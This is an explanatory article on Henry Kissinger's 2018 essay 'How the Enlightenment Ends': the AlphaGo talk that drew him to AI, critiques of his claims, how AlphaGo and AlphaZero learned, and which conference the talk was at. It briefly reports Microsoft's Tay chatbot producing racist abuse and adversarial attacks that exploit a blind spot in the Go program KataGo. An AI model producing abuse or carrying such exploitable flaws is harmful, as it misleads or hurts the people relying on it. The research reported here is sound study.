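# Henry Kissinger's story of how a conference talk on AlphaGo drew him to artificial intelligence

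## What Kissinger wrote in 2018

"How the Enlightenment Ends" is an essay on artificial intelligence by Henry Kissinger, who directed American foreign policy for much of the 1970s. *The Atlantic* published it online in May 2018 and in print in the June issue. Kissinger was not a technologist, and he began by explaining how he came to the subject. He nearly skipped a session on AI at a conference, but he stayed and heard about a computer program that played the board game Go.

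Kissinger tells the story in only a few sentences of *How the Enlightenment Ends*. Three years earlier, he wrote, he was at a conference "on transatlantic issues" with AI on the agenda. He was "on the verge of skipping that session", which was far from the matters he normally dealt with, but its opening "held me in my seat". The talk was about a program that would soon challenge international Go champions. The speaker insisted that nobody could have programmed this ability in beforehand, and that the machine had trained itself by playing game after game against itself and learning from its mistakes. Kissinger added that in the months after the talk, a program named AlphaGo, from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, decisively beat the world's greatest players.

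Kissinger named neither the conference nor the speaker, though his phrase "his machine" suggests that the speaker helped build it. In the 2018 account, Kissinger stayed because of the opening of the talk, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, does not appear. In later tellings, Schmidt persuades him to stay.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and the one who controls more territory wins. Kissinger writes that each player has 180 or 181 pieces, depending on colour. A full set has that many, enough to fill all 361 points of the board, but most games end well before the stones run out. Kissinger was amazed because Go had been so hard to program. It has few rules, but it has so many possible positions, and good positions are so hard to define, that computers took years longer to beat the best humans at Go than at chess.

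He had served Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state, and opinion of him was bitterly divided. When the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) invited him to discuss the essay in February 2019, MIT's *Agenda* (2019) introduced him as a Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Protesters gathered nearby under a banner reading "war criminal", according to *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019) in the student newspaper, The Tech. *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, in The Nation, called it "weird" that the architect of the secret bombing of Cambodia appeared as the humanist on a conference programme.

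Kissinger's age also drew notice. He was 94 when the essay appeared, since it was online by 19 May 2018, when the GovLab, a research centre, posted extracts on its blog, and he would turn 100 on 27 May 2023 (Fortune, 2023). According to RealClearWorld's *Kissinger Foresaw the Power and Potential of AI* (2024), many readers were surprised that he had a view on AI at all. At MIT, the columnist Thomas Friedman told him that he was the only person Friedman knew who had taken up AI in his mid-90s, though by the essay's dating he had started a few years earlier.

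### From a board game to the Age of Reason

Between the talk and the essay, Kissinger, "aware of my lack of technical competence in this field", organised what he calls informal dialogues, with help from acquaintances in technology and the humanities. He says the discussions made his concerns grow, but does not name the participants or report what any of them argued. Wladawsky-Berger (2019), a technology blogger who heard Kissinger speak at MIT, reports him saying that the discussions ran for three years and left him increasingly worried that technical knowledge of AI was far ahead of any understanding of its political and human effects. Some of his answer to the question the talk raised therefore came from other people, though how much is unknown.

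A conventional program carries out steps that a programmer has worked out, but Kissinger understood the Go program to have acquired a skill that nobody put there. (AlphaGo in fact started from records of human games; a successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from the rules alone.) He generalised from this to ask what would happen to history once machines "acquired knowledge by processes particular to themselves" and applied it to ends that fit no category of human understanding. Human history, he suggested, might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture that was "incomprehensible and even awe-inspiring to them". The comparison holds even if the machines are not hostile, because it depends only on people being unable to make sense of them.

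Kissinger then chooses the printing press as a precedent of comparable scale. By his account, the press allowed the search for empirical knowledge to displace religious doctrine, and an Age of Reason gradually replaced an Age of Religion and shaped the present world order. He argues that AI now threatens that order and that the result "may be" a world that relies on data and algorithms, with no ethical or philosophical norms to govern them. He sees an early sign of this change in the internet, where he says users retrieve information but seldom think about what it means, and political leaders lose the time to reflect as one small group after another puts pressure on them. He cites no studies for these claims, which read as the observations of someone who disliked what he saw.

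He has three worries about AI itself, and Go supplies the material for the second.

Kissinger's first concern is that AI may produce results nobody intended. He thinks machines are more likely to misinterpret instructions, because they lack context, than to turn on their creators as in science fiction. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was designed for friendly conversation but produced racist abuse. He acknowledges that some technologists blamed a badly designed experiment, but he thinks the difficulty is general because people disagree about what counts as offensive.

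The second worry applies even when AI does exactly what people ask. Kissinger writes that people used to play Go both to win and to learn strategies that might help them elsewhere in life. A program plays only to win, and by winning in ways no human had conceived, it changed the game's purpose. He fears something similar on a larger scale if, for instance, children learn their values by conversing with algorithms.

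The third is that AI may reach its goals but be unable to explain how. The title refers to this worry. Kissinger writes that every civilisation has had a way to explain the world: religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, history in the 19th century, ideology in the 20th. If AI surpasses human powers of explanation, societies may no longer be able to interpret their world "in terms that are meaningful to them". He cites AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess from the rules alone and within hours played better than the masters, in a style new to the game. He also suggests that "artificial intelligence" may be the wrong name. He argues that the machines memorise and compute, and that people who mistake this for thinking, or who simply accept the results, risk losing the capacity to think.

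### The call for a philosophy and a commission

Near the end of the essay, Kissinger writes that the Enlightenment began with philosophical insights that a new technology then spread, whereas the present age has "generated a potentially dominating technology in search of a guiding philosophy." This line, the best known in the essay, fits poorly with his own history. He dates the printing press to the 15th century and says it made the Age of Reason possible, which puts the technology well before the philosophy in that case too. If so, a technology that arrives before its philosophy is less new than he suggests, and the lack of a philosophy in 2018 is weaker evidence that an era was ending.

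Kissinger asked AI developers to consider questions like his and build the answers into their engineering. He suggested that the US government consider "a presidential commission of eminent thinkers" to help develop a national vision. He wanted the country to give AI high priority, "above all, from the point of view of relating AI to humanistic traditions", and complained that governments were more likely to study its uses in security and intelligence than its effects on the human condition.

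Officials quickly took up the request, but with a different emphasis. That same May, Defense Secretary James Mattis wrote to President Trump to urge a national AI strategy and a presidential commission. The memo quoted Kissinger's article, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by VentureBeat (2018). In the wording MeriTalk reproduces, the commission was to help make the United States a leader in both defence and the "transformation of the human condition". Kissinger had used that last phrase to describe something governments were neglecting to examine. He later made his case in person at a White House technology summit, where he referred the heads of Microsoft, Google and IBM to the article, according to a source in the Washington Examiner's *Henry Kissinger warns tech, political leaders at White House about unregulated AI*.

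Congress did create a commission, through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. It was called the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and chaired by Eric Schmidt, according to court exhibits from EPIC, a privacy group. Its vice chairman was a defence specialist, and the other commissioners included the chief executive of Oracle. The commission dealt with security questions, which Kissinger had expected governments to pursue anyway, and none of this shows that his essay led to its creation. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which researches AI safety, linked to the essay on its news page on 1 June 2018.

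### Does AI set its own objectives?

Kissinger distinguishes AI from older machinery. "Automation deals with means," he writes, while AI "deals with ends; it establishes its own objectives."

This is wrong for the programs he had in mind. AlphaGo's developers gave it the goal of winning at Go. AlphaZero's goal is also set for it. At the end of each training game, the training procedure scores the result by the rules: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. It then adjusts the program's neural network so that its predictions come closer to the actual result, and the probabilities it gives to moves come closer to those produced by a search through possible continuations. The program can find surprising ways to win, but it has no means of choosing a different goal.

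Other passages in the essay are consistent with this. Kissinger writes of Go that AI "knows only one purpose: to win", and is likely to win "any game assigned to it", which means someone must assign the game. His first worry, about misinterpreted instructions, also makes sense only if people give the instructions.

A weaker claim is still true, which is that a program trying to win a long game must make many smaller decisions, such as which corner to fight for and when to abandon a group of stones, and no designer wrote those aims down. Kissinger's remark that AI makes "strategic judgments about the future" describes these decisions well, and they do distinguish AlphaGo from a machine that repeats fixed steps. But they are still choices about how to reach a goal. If people set the goal and the machine finds an unforeseen route to it, then people need to specify the goal carefully and check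 the routes. The Inca comparison suggests a harder problem, because the Spanish arrived in Peru with purposes of their own.

At MIT in 2019, Kissinger gave another example, self-driving cars that inch forward at a red light. "Where do they learn that?" he asked. "That's not in their instructions." The Tech corrected him in brackets, writing that either engineers had programmed the cars to do it or the cars had learned it from data on human drivers.

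By August 2019, Kissinger had put his name to the opposite view. *The Metamorphosis*, an article he wrote for The Atlantic with Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, says AI "does not have independently developed intent or goals". It cites the 2018 essay with approval but does not mention the change. His two co-authors, who knew the technology, may have talked him out of his earlier view, but the article does not say who wrote which sentence.

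### Is the Enlightenment ending?

The fullest reply to the title came from Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology then based in Berlin. Hui first answered Kissinger in a New York lecture in October 2018. The lecture's announcement, *What Begins After the End of Enlightenment?* (Hui, 2018), placed Kissinger among counter-Enlightenment thinkers. Hui's long essay three months later, *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (Hui, 2019), states that "Kissinger is wrong—the Enlightenment has not ended".

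Kissinger treats the Enlightenment as a set of ideas that technology spread. Hui replies that modern technology is itself a form of knowledge and rationality, and that it became the Enlightenment's political project by spreading across the world. Hui therefore sees a more powerful reasoning machine as "not a rupture, but the continuation of the Enlightenment", and thinks Kissinger has mistaken the Enlightenment's success for its end.

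Hui also thinks that Kissinger leaves out the politics. Ships, maps and guns allowed Europe to colonise much of the world and make its own modernity the standard for everyone else. Now other countries, China above all, have the same technology and may pull ahead. Hui finds in the essay a familiar lament for the decline of the West, and points out that Kissinger wrote his undergraduate thesis partly on Oswald Spengler, the German theorist of that decline. The link is suggestive, but a student thesis is weak evidence of what Kissinger was thinking at 94. Hui is also a little unfair about the ending, which he describes as a call to make AI research an urgent national priority. Kissinger mainly wanted the country to study what AI meant.

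Kissinger has a good case here, because he and Hui have different ideas of reason. Kissinger's Enlightenment "sought to submit traditional verities to a liberated, analytic human reason". The word "human" matters because someone who lives by that standard accepts a claim after following the reasons for it, whereas Hui's rationality can exist in a machine whose reasoning nobody follows. A society could therefore have more rational technology than ever and fewer people who can give reasons for what they rely on, and both men would be right. Hui nearly concedes this when he writes that technology "has ended or accomplished the Enlightenment" and now goes its own way. He then disagrees with Kissinger about the remedy, because Kissinger wants a guiding philosophy and Hui wants many, each growing out of a particular place and its picture of the cosmos, an idea he calls "cosmotechnics".

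Comments by Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, the company that built these programs, support Kissinger's point about the missing explanations. Hassabis called parts of AlphaZero's decision-making a "black box", Wilkenfeld reports in *The New Atlantis*. One example was how the program weighs a rook against a knight. "We don't actually know," Hassabis said.

But inquiry normally starts from not yet knowing. The 2019 Atlantic article itself describes chess experts studying AlphaZero's moves and trying to work what they found into their own play, a response very much in the spirit of the Enlightenment. Kissinger's argument holds only if people stop doing this and take the machine's word instead. In 2018 he warned that they might, but he had no evidence that they had. The body of his essay, with its "may" and "might" and its long runs of questions, is more careful than its title. Kissinger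 was less careful later. In the conversation Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher (2021) held for *Does Artificial Intelligence Herald a New Era in Human History?*, he took the position that AI signals the end of the age of reason that began in the 17th century.

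## How AlphaGo learned, and what the essay got wrong

Kissinger's essay describes the speaker's machine as starting with "Go's basic rules" and surpassing "the skills of its human mentors" by playing itself. AlphaGo did play itself millions of times, but only after training on records of games between people. DeepMind first published a program that learned Go from the rules alone in October 2017, well after the talk.

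### The programs and their matches

AlphaGo grew out of an experiment in imitating human players. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (December 2014), Maddison, Huang and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn to judge Go moves from examples. They used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on an online Go server, and the network had to predict the move the human player made in each. It was right in 55% of positions it had not seen before, about as often as one of the authors, a strong player. Earlier programs were right in 35% to 39%. Although the network had not trained by playing against itself, it beat the older program GnuGo in 97% of games by playing its first choice every time, without looking ahead.

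AlphaGo added self-play and a search through possible continuations. Between 5 and 9 October 2015 it won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion, but it won their five faster, informal games only 3–2. The result became public on 27 January 2016, when the AFP report *Game over?* (2016) also announced a match in March against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Lee was confident of winning "at least this time" but lost 4–1. In January 2017 a stronger version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. In May it beat the world number one, Ke Jie, 3–0, and DeepMind then retired it from competition, as Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reported.

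| Date | Program | Learned from | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | human games, then self-play | Fan Hui | 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | human games, then self-play | Lee Sedol | 4–1 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | human games, then self-play | Ke Jie | 3–0 |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero (3 days' training) | self-play only | the AlphaGo that beat Lee | 100–0 |
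| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero (40 days' training) | self-play only | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
| December 2017 | AlphaZero | self-play only | AlphaGo Zero (3 days' training) | 60–40 |
| December 2017 | AlphaZero, at chess | self-play only | Stockfish, a leading chess program | 28 wins, 72 draws |

The dates for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are those of publication.

### How the first AlphaGo learned

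A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. A program needs a way to choose which moves to examine and a way to judge who is ahead without playing to the end. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural network for each task.

The policy network gave every legal move a probability. It closely resembled the 2014 network and learned in the same way, training for three weeks on 28.4 million positions from games between strong human players. By the end it could predict the human move 57% of the time.

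The next stage used self-play to train the network to win games rather than predict human moves. A copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's moves less likely. This stage took one day and covered 1.28 million games, in 10,000 batches of 128. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one that had only imitated people.

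The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on the human games, but it memorised their results. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same outcome, so the network could recall a game's result without learning to evaluate the position. Its error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore had the improved policy network play 30 million more games against itself and took one position from each. The two errors then almost matched, at about 0.23.

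In a match, AlphaGo combines the two networks in a tree search. It runs many simulated continuations from the current position, and at each step it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through that move, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. The search therefore starts with the moves that the policy network rates as most probable, and drops them if the results are poor. At the end of each simulated line, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game. When time is up, it plays the move that the search visited most.

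The P in this formula came from the network trained only to imitate human moves. The self-play version was the stronger player on its own, but the search worked better with the imitation network. Silver and colleagues suggest that this was because people choose a diverse range of promising moves, while self-play trains a network to favor a single best move. So in the program that beat Fan Hui, human games still determined which moves the search tried first, and self-play mainly helped the program estimate who was winning.

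### Starting from the rules alone

AlphaGo Zero did away with the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a network whose settings were random, so that its first games were random too. A single network produced both the move probabilities and the estimate of who would win. After each round of games, training adjusted it to reduce

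(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the actual result, v is the network's prediction of it, π represents the move probabilities from the search, and p represents the network's own. The last term keeps the network's settings, θ, from growing too large. The method works because the search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. As the network learns to imitate the search, the next search becomes stronger and gives the network better moves to imitate.

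AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 in a match. A larger network, which trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

The team also trained an identical network on human games for comparison. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences, then played previously unknown variations more often. It learned "ladders" surprisingly late. These are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, and human beginners learn them early.

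AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that it overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. A big reason it took so little time was that 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating the practice games.

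### Why the talk sounds like a later program

Kissinger's description of the talk fits AlphaGo Zero, not the program that existed in 2015 or early 2016. Much of it is true of both, since nobody programmed their skill in by hand and both improved by playing themselves. But he describes a program that began with only the rules, whereas AlphaGo first learned from 160,000 human games. His reference to "human mentors" is odd, because a program that begins with only the rules has none. The phrase may come from something the speaker said about the players whose games AlphaGo learned from, or Kissinger may just have meant the engineers.

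One explanation is that the speaker simplified. Self-play was the striking part of the work, and a speaker at a conference on transatlantic affairs could easily have left out the earlier training on human games. But even a short account can include it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a brief summary for the public, covers the human games in one sentence before it turns to self-play.

The other explanation is that later reading changed Kissinger's memory of the talk. He wrote the essay after AlphaZero came out, and near the end he says that program received "only the basic rules of the game". He describes the machine in the talk in almost the same words. DeepMind's descriptions of AlphaGo had also changed by then. In May 2017 its lead researcher, David Silver, told an audience in China that the version playing Ke Jie had trained entirely on games that earlier versions played against themselves,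 according to Okun, who reported from the event. (The AlphaGo Zero paper says that the version that played Ke Jie began its training with human data.) Anyone who followed the news in 2017 could have concluded that AlphaGo had always taught itself.

Neither the essay nor DeepMind's papers settle which explanation is right, and both may be.

The error barely weakens Kissinger's argument about machines that learn in their own way. In 2015 AlphaGo was a weak example of such a machine, because so much of its knowledge came from people. By the time he published, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were much better examples, and he may have mistakenly described one of them instead.

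### The "Deep Think" computer

In a 2021 TIME interview, *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, Kissinger gave another account of a self-taught machine. He said a "Deep Think computer" had learned chess in four hours by playing against itself. According to him, it then played chess that no human being had ever seen, and "our best computers only beat it occasionally."

He almost certainly meant AlphaZero. The four hours match the time AlphaZero took to overtake Stockfish, and the essay had already described AlphaZero's chess in similar terms. Stockfish won none of the 100 games in their match. "Deep Think" may be a slip for DeepMind, or a blend of that name with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. The name may mislead readers today because Google now uses it for a much later system, a reasoning mode of its Gemini models. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology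 and beyond*, credits that mode with a gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and says AlphaGo inspired its approach there.

The slip makes the second explanation of the conference story a little more plausible, since it shows that he could remember roughly what a program did without remembering which one it was. But he made the slip at 98, three years after the essay.

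### Could people learn the machine's moves?

Kissinger wrote that AlphaGo had won with moves "that humans had not conceived and have not yet successfully learned to overcome". He asked whether such moves were beyond the human brain or whether people could learn them "now that they have been demonstrated by a new master".

The best-known example is Move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, and commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Two games later, Lee won with a move that Google DeepMind says was just as unlikely, so AlphaGo could be beaten even then.

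Signs of an answer appeared a year before the essay. Ke Jie began the 2017 match by playing early at a corner point that AlphaGo favoured but professionals rarely chose. Hassabis and Silver (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo's next move* that "Ke Jie was playing it at its own game." That was one opening by one player, but researchers have since studied the whole profession.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They had KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, choose its own move in each position from the first 60 moves of every game. Each player's move scored 100, minus one for every percentage point of winning chance it gave up compared with KataGo's choice. The scores barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's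 victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017.

The researchers also measured originality by finding the point at which each game first departed from every earlier game in the database. That point had been coming later and later, as expected with a growing database, but after 2016 it suddenly came earlier. New moves also got better. Before the strong programs arrived, professionals' new moves scored 0.61 points below familiar ones on average, and afterwards the gap was only about 0.09.

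Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, and by that point 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would be no help. Memorisation may therefore explain part of the improvement, but it cannot explain all of it. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human players and a program similar to AlphaGo Zero choose the same move, as copying would produce.

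A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the programs caused the change, but the review *Computers and chess masters* describes better evidence. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The review also reports that the quality of play stayed fairly flat until a free program came out in early 2017, and that younger players gained more than older ones. Seeing AlphaGo's moves was apparently not enough, and players improved once they had their own program to consult and practise with. That kind of learning is more demanding than the demonstration Kissinger had in mind.

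The chess evidence is more direct, but it comes from far fewer people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas inside AlphaZero that human players did not have. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines its search had rejected, and looked for simple patterns in the network's internal activity that were stronger in the preferred line. They kept a pattern as a candidate concept only if examples of it helped another AI program to learn, and if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

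They then turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the enemy king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off the king, but it is the only way to keep the advantage. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters found its moves more often than before. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the team concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge was "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

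That is close to a direct answer to Kissinger's question, but it has limits. The study included only four players, all among the strongest in the world, so it gives little evidence of what anyone else could learn. It measured how well they agreed with AlphaZero on selected puzzles, not whether they went on to win more games. The researchers also filtered out any concept they could not teach to another program, so the study shows that people can learn some of what AlphaZero knows, but leaves open how much they cannot learn.

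People have also learned to beat programs of this kind. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo. It found that KataGo badly misjudges certain groups of stones that form a ring and fails to rescue them in time. One of the researchers, an amateur player, learned the trick and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. This does not show that AlphaGo had the same flaw. A computer had to find KataGo's flaw first, but a person then learned to exploit it from the computer, much as Ke Jie had learned his opening.

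KataGo's developer has tried to fix this weakness by training the program on such positions. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacker still won 65% of its games against a version from December 2023. The developer added more examples, and another attacker won 56% against the version from May 2024, even though KataGo was searching far more deeply. According to the paper, the ring-shaped positions that caused these losses are easy for a human to play correctly.

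## Which conference it was, and in which year

The talk probably took place at the Bilderberg Meeting of June 2015, although later writers usually place it at the June 2016 meeting. Most of the evidence favours 2015, but no known first-hand account settles the question.

### The Bilderberg Meeting and its rule

The Bilderberg Meeting, which began in 1954, is a private annual conference for politicians, executives, academics and journalists from Europe and North America. Bilderberg Meetings (2016) put the usual attendance at 120 to 150 people, about two thirds of them European and about a third from politics and government. Nobody takes minutes, votes or writes a report. The organisers publish lists of topics and participants shortly before each meeting, but Sanburn (2016), in *What to Know About the Bilderberg Group’s Secret Annual Meeting*, wrote that little was known about what guests said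 and that conspiracy theorists had spent decades trying to decode the group.

The guests talk under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London home of the Royal Institute of International Affairs. In Bilderberg's wording, participants "are free to use the information received" but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of any other participant. The Local, an English-language news site, quoted the same wording from the conference's website in 2015, so the rule applied in both years in question. DW's *The mystery of the Bilderberg conference* (2015) says the institute established the rule in 1927, but overstates it as a duty of "absolute confidentiality" about what people say.

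Kissinger's 2018 account mostly keeps to the Chatham House Rule, repeating what the speaker said without naming him. The rule allows a guest to name the conference, but Bilderberg publishes its list of participants, so a reader who knew both the conference and the subject of the talk could have narrowed the speaker down to a few people. Kissinger was less careful about the speaker's affiliation. He writes of "his machine" and then names AlphaGo, which nearly reveals where the speaker worked.

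The rule would explain his silence if the conference was Bilderberg, but many other policy conferences use the same rule, so his silence is not evidence that he meant Bilderberg.

### How Bilderberg entered the story

The name Bilderberg comes from the introduction to TIME's November 2021 interview with Kissinger and Schmidt about their new book. The reporter writes there that Kissinger became intrigued by AI after Schmidt persuaded him to attend a lecture "while at the Bilderberg conference in 2016". In the interview itself, Kissinger talks about his undergraduate thesis, a visit to Google and the seminars he later held with Schmidt, but he does not mention Bilderberg or any other conference.

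The sentence that names Bilderberg is the reporter's and gives no source. The reporter may well have heard the name from one of the two men. TIME condensed and edited the interview, and either man could have mentioned Bilderberg in a part that the magazine cut or before the recording began.

Kissinger told the story again the following month, in the Council on Foreign Relations' Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology. He said he had got into the subject "by accident", through a lecture he was trying to avoid. He named Schmidt but not the lecturer, the conference or the year, even though TIME had already reported the conference and the year.

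Eighteen months later, Bove (2023) traced Kissinger's interest in AI to the 2016 Bilderberg conference in a Fortune article, *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*. Bove wrote that Kissinger attended the conference at Schmidt's invitation, "according to a 2021 Time article", but TIME had written that Kissinger was already there when Schmidt talked him into going to one lecture.

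Fortune's version is also unlikely. Kissinger was a long-time Bilderberg regular and did not need the chairman of Google to get him in. He was certainly there the year before, since Digital Journal's *Never mind the G7 or Davos, it’s Bilderberg time* named both him and Schmidt among the guests in Austria in June 2015. Bove seems to have compressed TIME's sentence and turned an invitation to a lecture into an invitation to the conference.

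Other writers repeated the year without the mistake about the invitation. Smith, in *Genesis*, a review of Kissinger's posthumous book of that name, gives "the 2016 Bilderberg meeting" as fact. These repetitions are not further evidence for the date unless the writer had a source other than TIME, and neither Bove nor Smith mentions one.

Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, explains the interest differently in his foreword to *Genesis* (2025), by Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt. He discusses the 2018 essay without naming a conference or a speaker, and argues that the interest came naturally to a man who had made his name in 1957 with a book on nuclear weapons. He also mentions a paper from January 1968 in which Kissinger proposed computers as a way for officials to cope with too much information. After a year in the Nixon administration, Kissinger tried to get such a computer for himself,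 and the CIA turned him down. None of this contradicts the conference story, but it makes Kissinger's interest in AI seem a little less accidental.

### Could it have been another conference?

Kissinger's phrase, a conference "on transatlantic issues", describes Bilderberg well enough, but it also describes other gatherings. Bilderberg's organisers say they designed the meeting to foster dialogue between Europe and North America.

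The best alternative to Bilderberg is a conference on the transatlantic partnership that the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, held on Long Island from 16 to 18 September 2016. Ditchley (2016) places Kissinger "at the fore" of the group, alongside the economist Larry Summers. The conference's subject fits the phrase better than Bilderberg's topics, which also included China, energy prices and the Middle East. However, no account of the Go talk mentions Ditchley, and the date fits poorly. The conference took place six months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and only 20 months before the publication of an essay that puts the talk three years back.

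The German Marshall Fund, which promotes cooperation between the United States and Europe, also gathered officials and executives in 2015. Its *Participants 2015* (2015) lists the mayor of Rotterdam, the speaker of the Swedish parliament and the head of the Belgian foreign ministry, along with guests from Japan and Morocco. Such a gathering would also fit the phrase, but nothing connects it with Kissinger's story.

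The evidence for Bilderberg is much stronger. A reporter who had spoken to both men named it as the conference, both men attended it, and the organisers listed AI as a topic in one of the two possible years.

### The dates people gave

The 2015 meeting took place from 11 to 14 June at a hotel in Telfs-Buchen, in the Austrian Alps, and the 2016 meeting from 9 to 12 June in Dresden. The participant lists for both years include Kissinger, Schmidt and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, so attendance does not show which meeting Kissinger meant. Vindobona's *Bilderberg 2015* (2015) and Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Liste der Bilderberg-Teilnehmer veröffentlicht* (2015) reprinted the first list, and TRANSCEND's *The List — Bilderberg 2016* (2016) reprinted the second.

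The accounts that date the talk differ on when it took place. Besides those already mentioned, they include two reports of Kissinger's February 2019 interview at MIT and a 2021 Newsweek interview.

| Account | Published | How it dates the talk | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger's essay | May 2018 | "Three years ago" | 2015 |
| The Tech, on the MIT interview | March 2019 | names the year | 2016 |
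| Wladawsky-Berger, on the MIT interview | May 2019 | names the year | 2015 |
| Newsweek interview | 2021 | five years ago | 2016 |
| TIME, reporter's introduction | November 2021 | names the year | 2016 |

Most of the rows support 2016, but the essay deserves more weight because it is the earliest account and Kissinger wrote it himself. It went online in mid-May 2018, and in it he dates the conference to three years earlier, which is within a month of the meeting in Austria. The Dresden meeting had taken place only 23 months before the essay appeared. Kissinger could have mistaken 23 months for three years, but an editor had presumably read the text.

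The MIT reports are harder to use because they cover the same conversation but give different years. The Tech says Kissinger became interested after a conference in 2016, while Wladawsky-Berger says he heard the talk in 2015. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that Kissinger repeated on stage the "three years ago" from his essay. A reporter counting back from February 2019 would then arrive at 2016, while a blogger with the essay at hand, like Wladawsky-Berger, would arrive at 2015. Without Kissinger's exact words, the MIT interview supports neither year, but it does show that the 2016 date had been reported more than two years before TIME printed it.

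The two accounts from 2021 do favour 2016, since by that autumn the Austrian meeting was more than six years in the past. But both come from the publicity for the same book, so they may share a single recollection, and TIME's reporter may have got the year by subtracting five from 2021. That would explain how the introduction could be right about the conference and wrong about the date, since people remember a conference's name better than its year. Kissinger's own figures were loose. He told TIME that he had studied AI "for four years", which implies a start in 2017 and fits neither meeting, unless he was counting from when he began to work on it seriously.

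### The agenda

Kissinger writes that "the subject of artificial intelligence appeared on the agenda". The 2015 agenda listed it by that name. DW reported in June of that year that the organisers' topics included chemical weapons, the Middle East, Russia, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence.

The ten topics that Bilderberg Meetings announced for its 2016 conference in Dresden did not include AI. They included current events, China and cyber security, and the closest to AI was the last, "technological innovation". Another was "precariat and middle class" (the precariat are people in insecure work), and a discussion of that could have touched on automation.

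This is good evidence for 2015, though it does not rule out 2016. The lists are short headings, and according to the conference's website there is "no detailed agenda". A talk on Go would fit under technological innovation, and the head of DeepMind attended the 2016 meeting in Dresden three months after AlphaGo's most famous victory, so somebody there probably talked about AI. But Kissinger remembered nearly skipping a session on artificial intelligence because the subject lay outside his usual concerns. He could have recognised the subject from the session's title in 2015, while in 2016 he would have needed to know what a vaguer title covered.

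### What AlphaGo had done by then

According to the essay, the speaker described a program that "would soon challenge international champions". In June 2015 AlphaGo had not yet played its first match against a professional, which came that October. By June 2016 it had beaten Lee Sedol in a match reported around the world.

Kissinger's next claim, that AlphaGo beat the world's greatest players in the months after the talk, fits either year. The match with Lee came nine months after the conference in Austria, and the match with Ke Jie came eleven months after the one in Dresden in June 2016.

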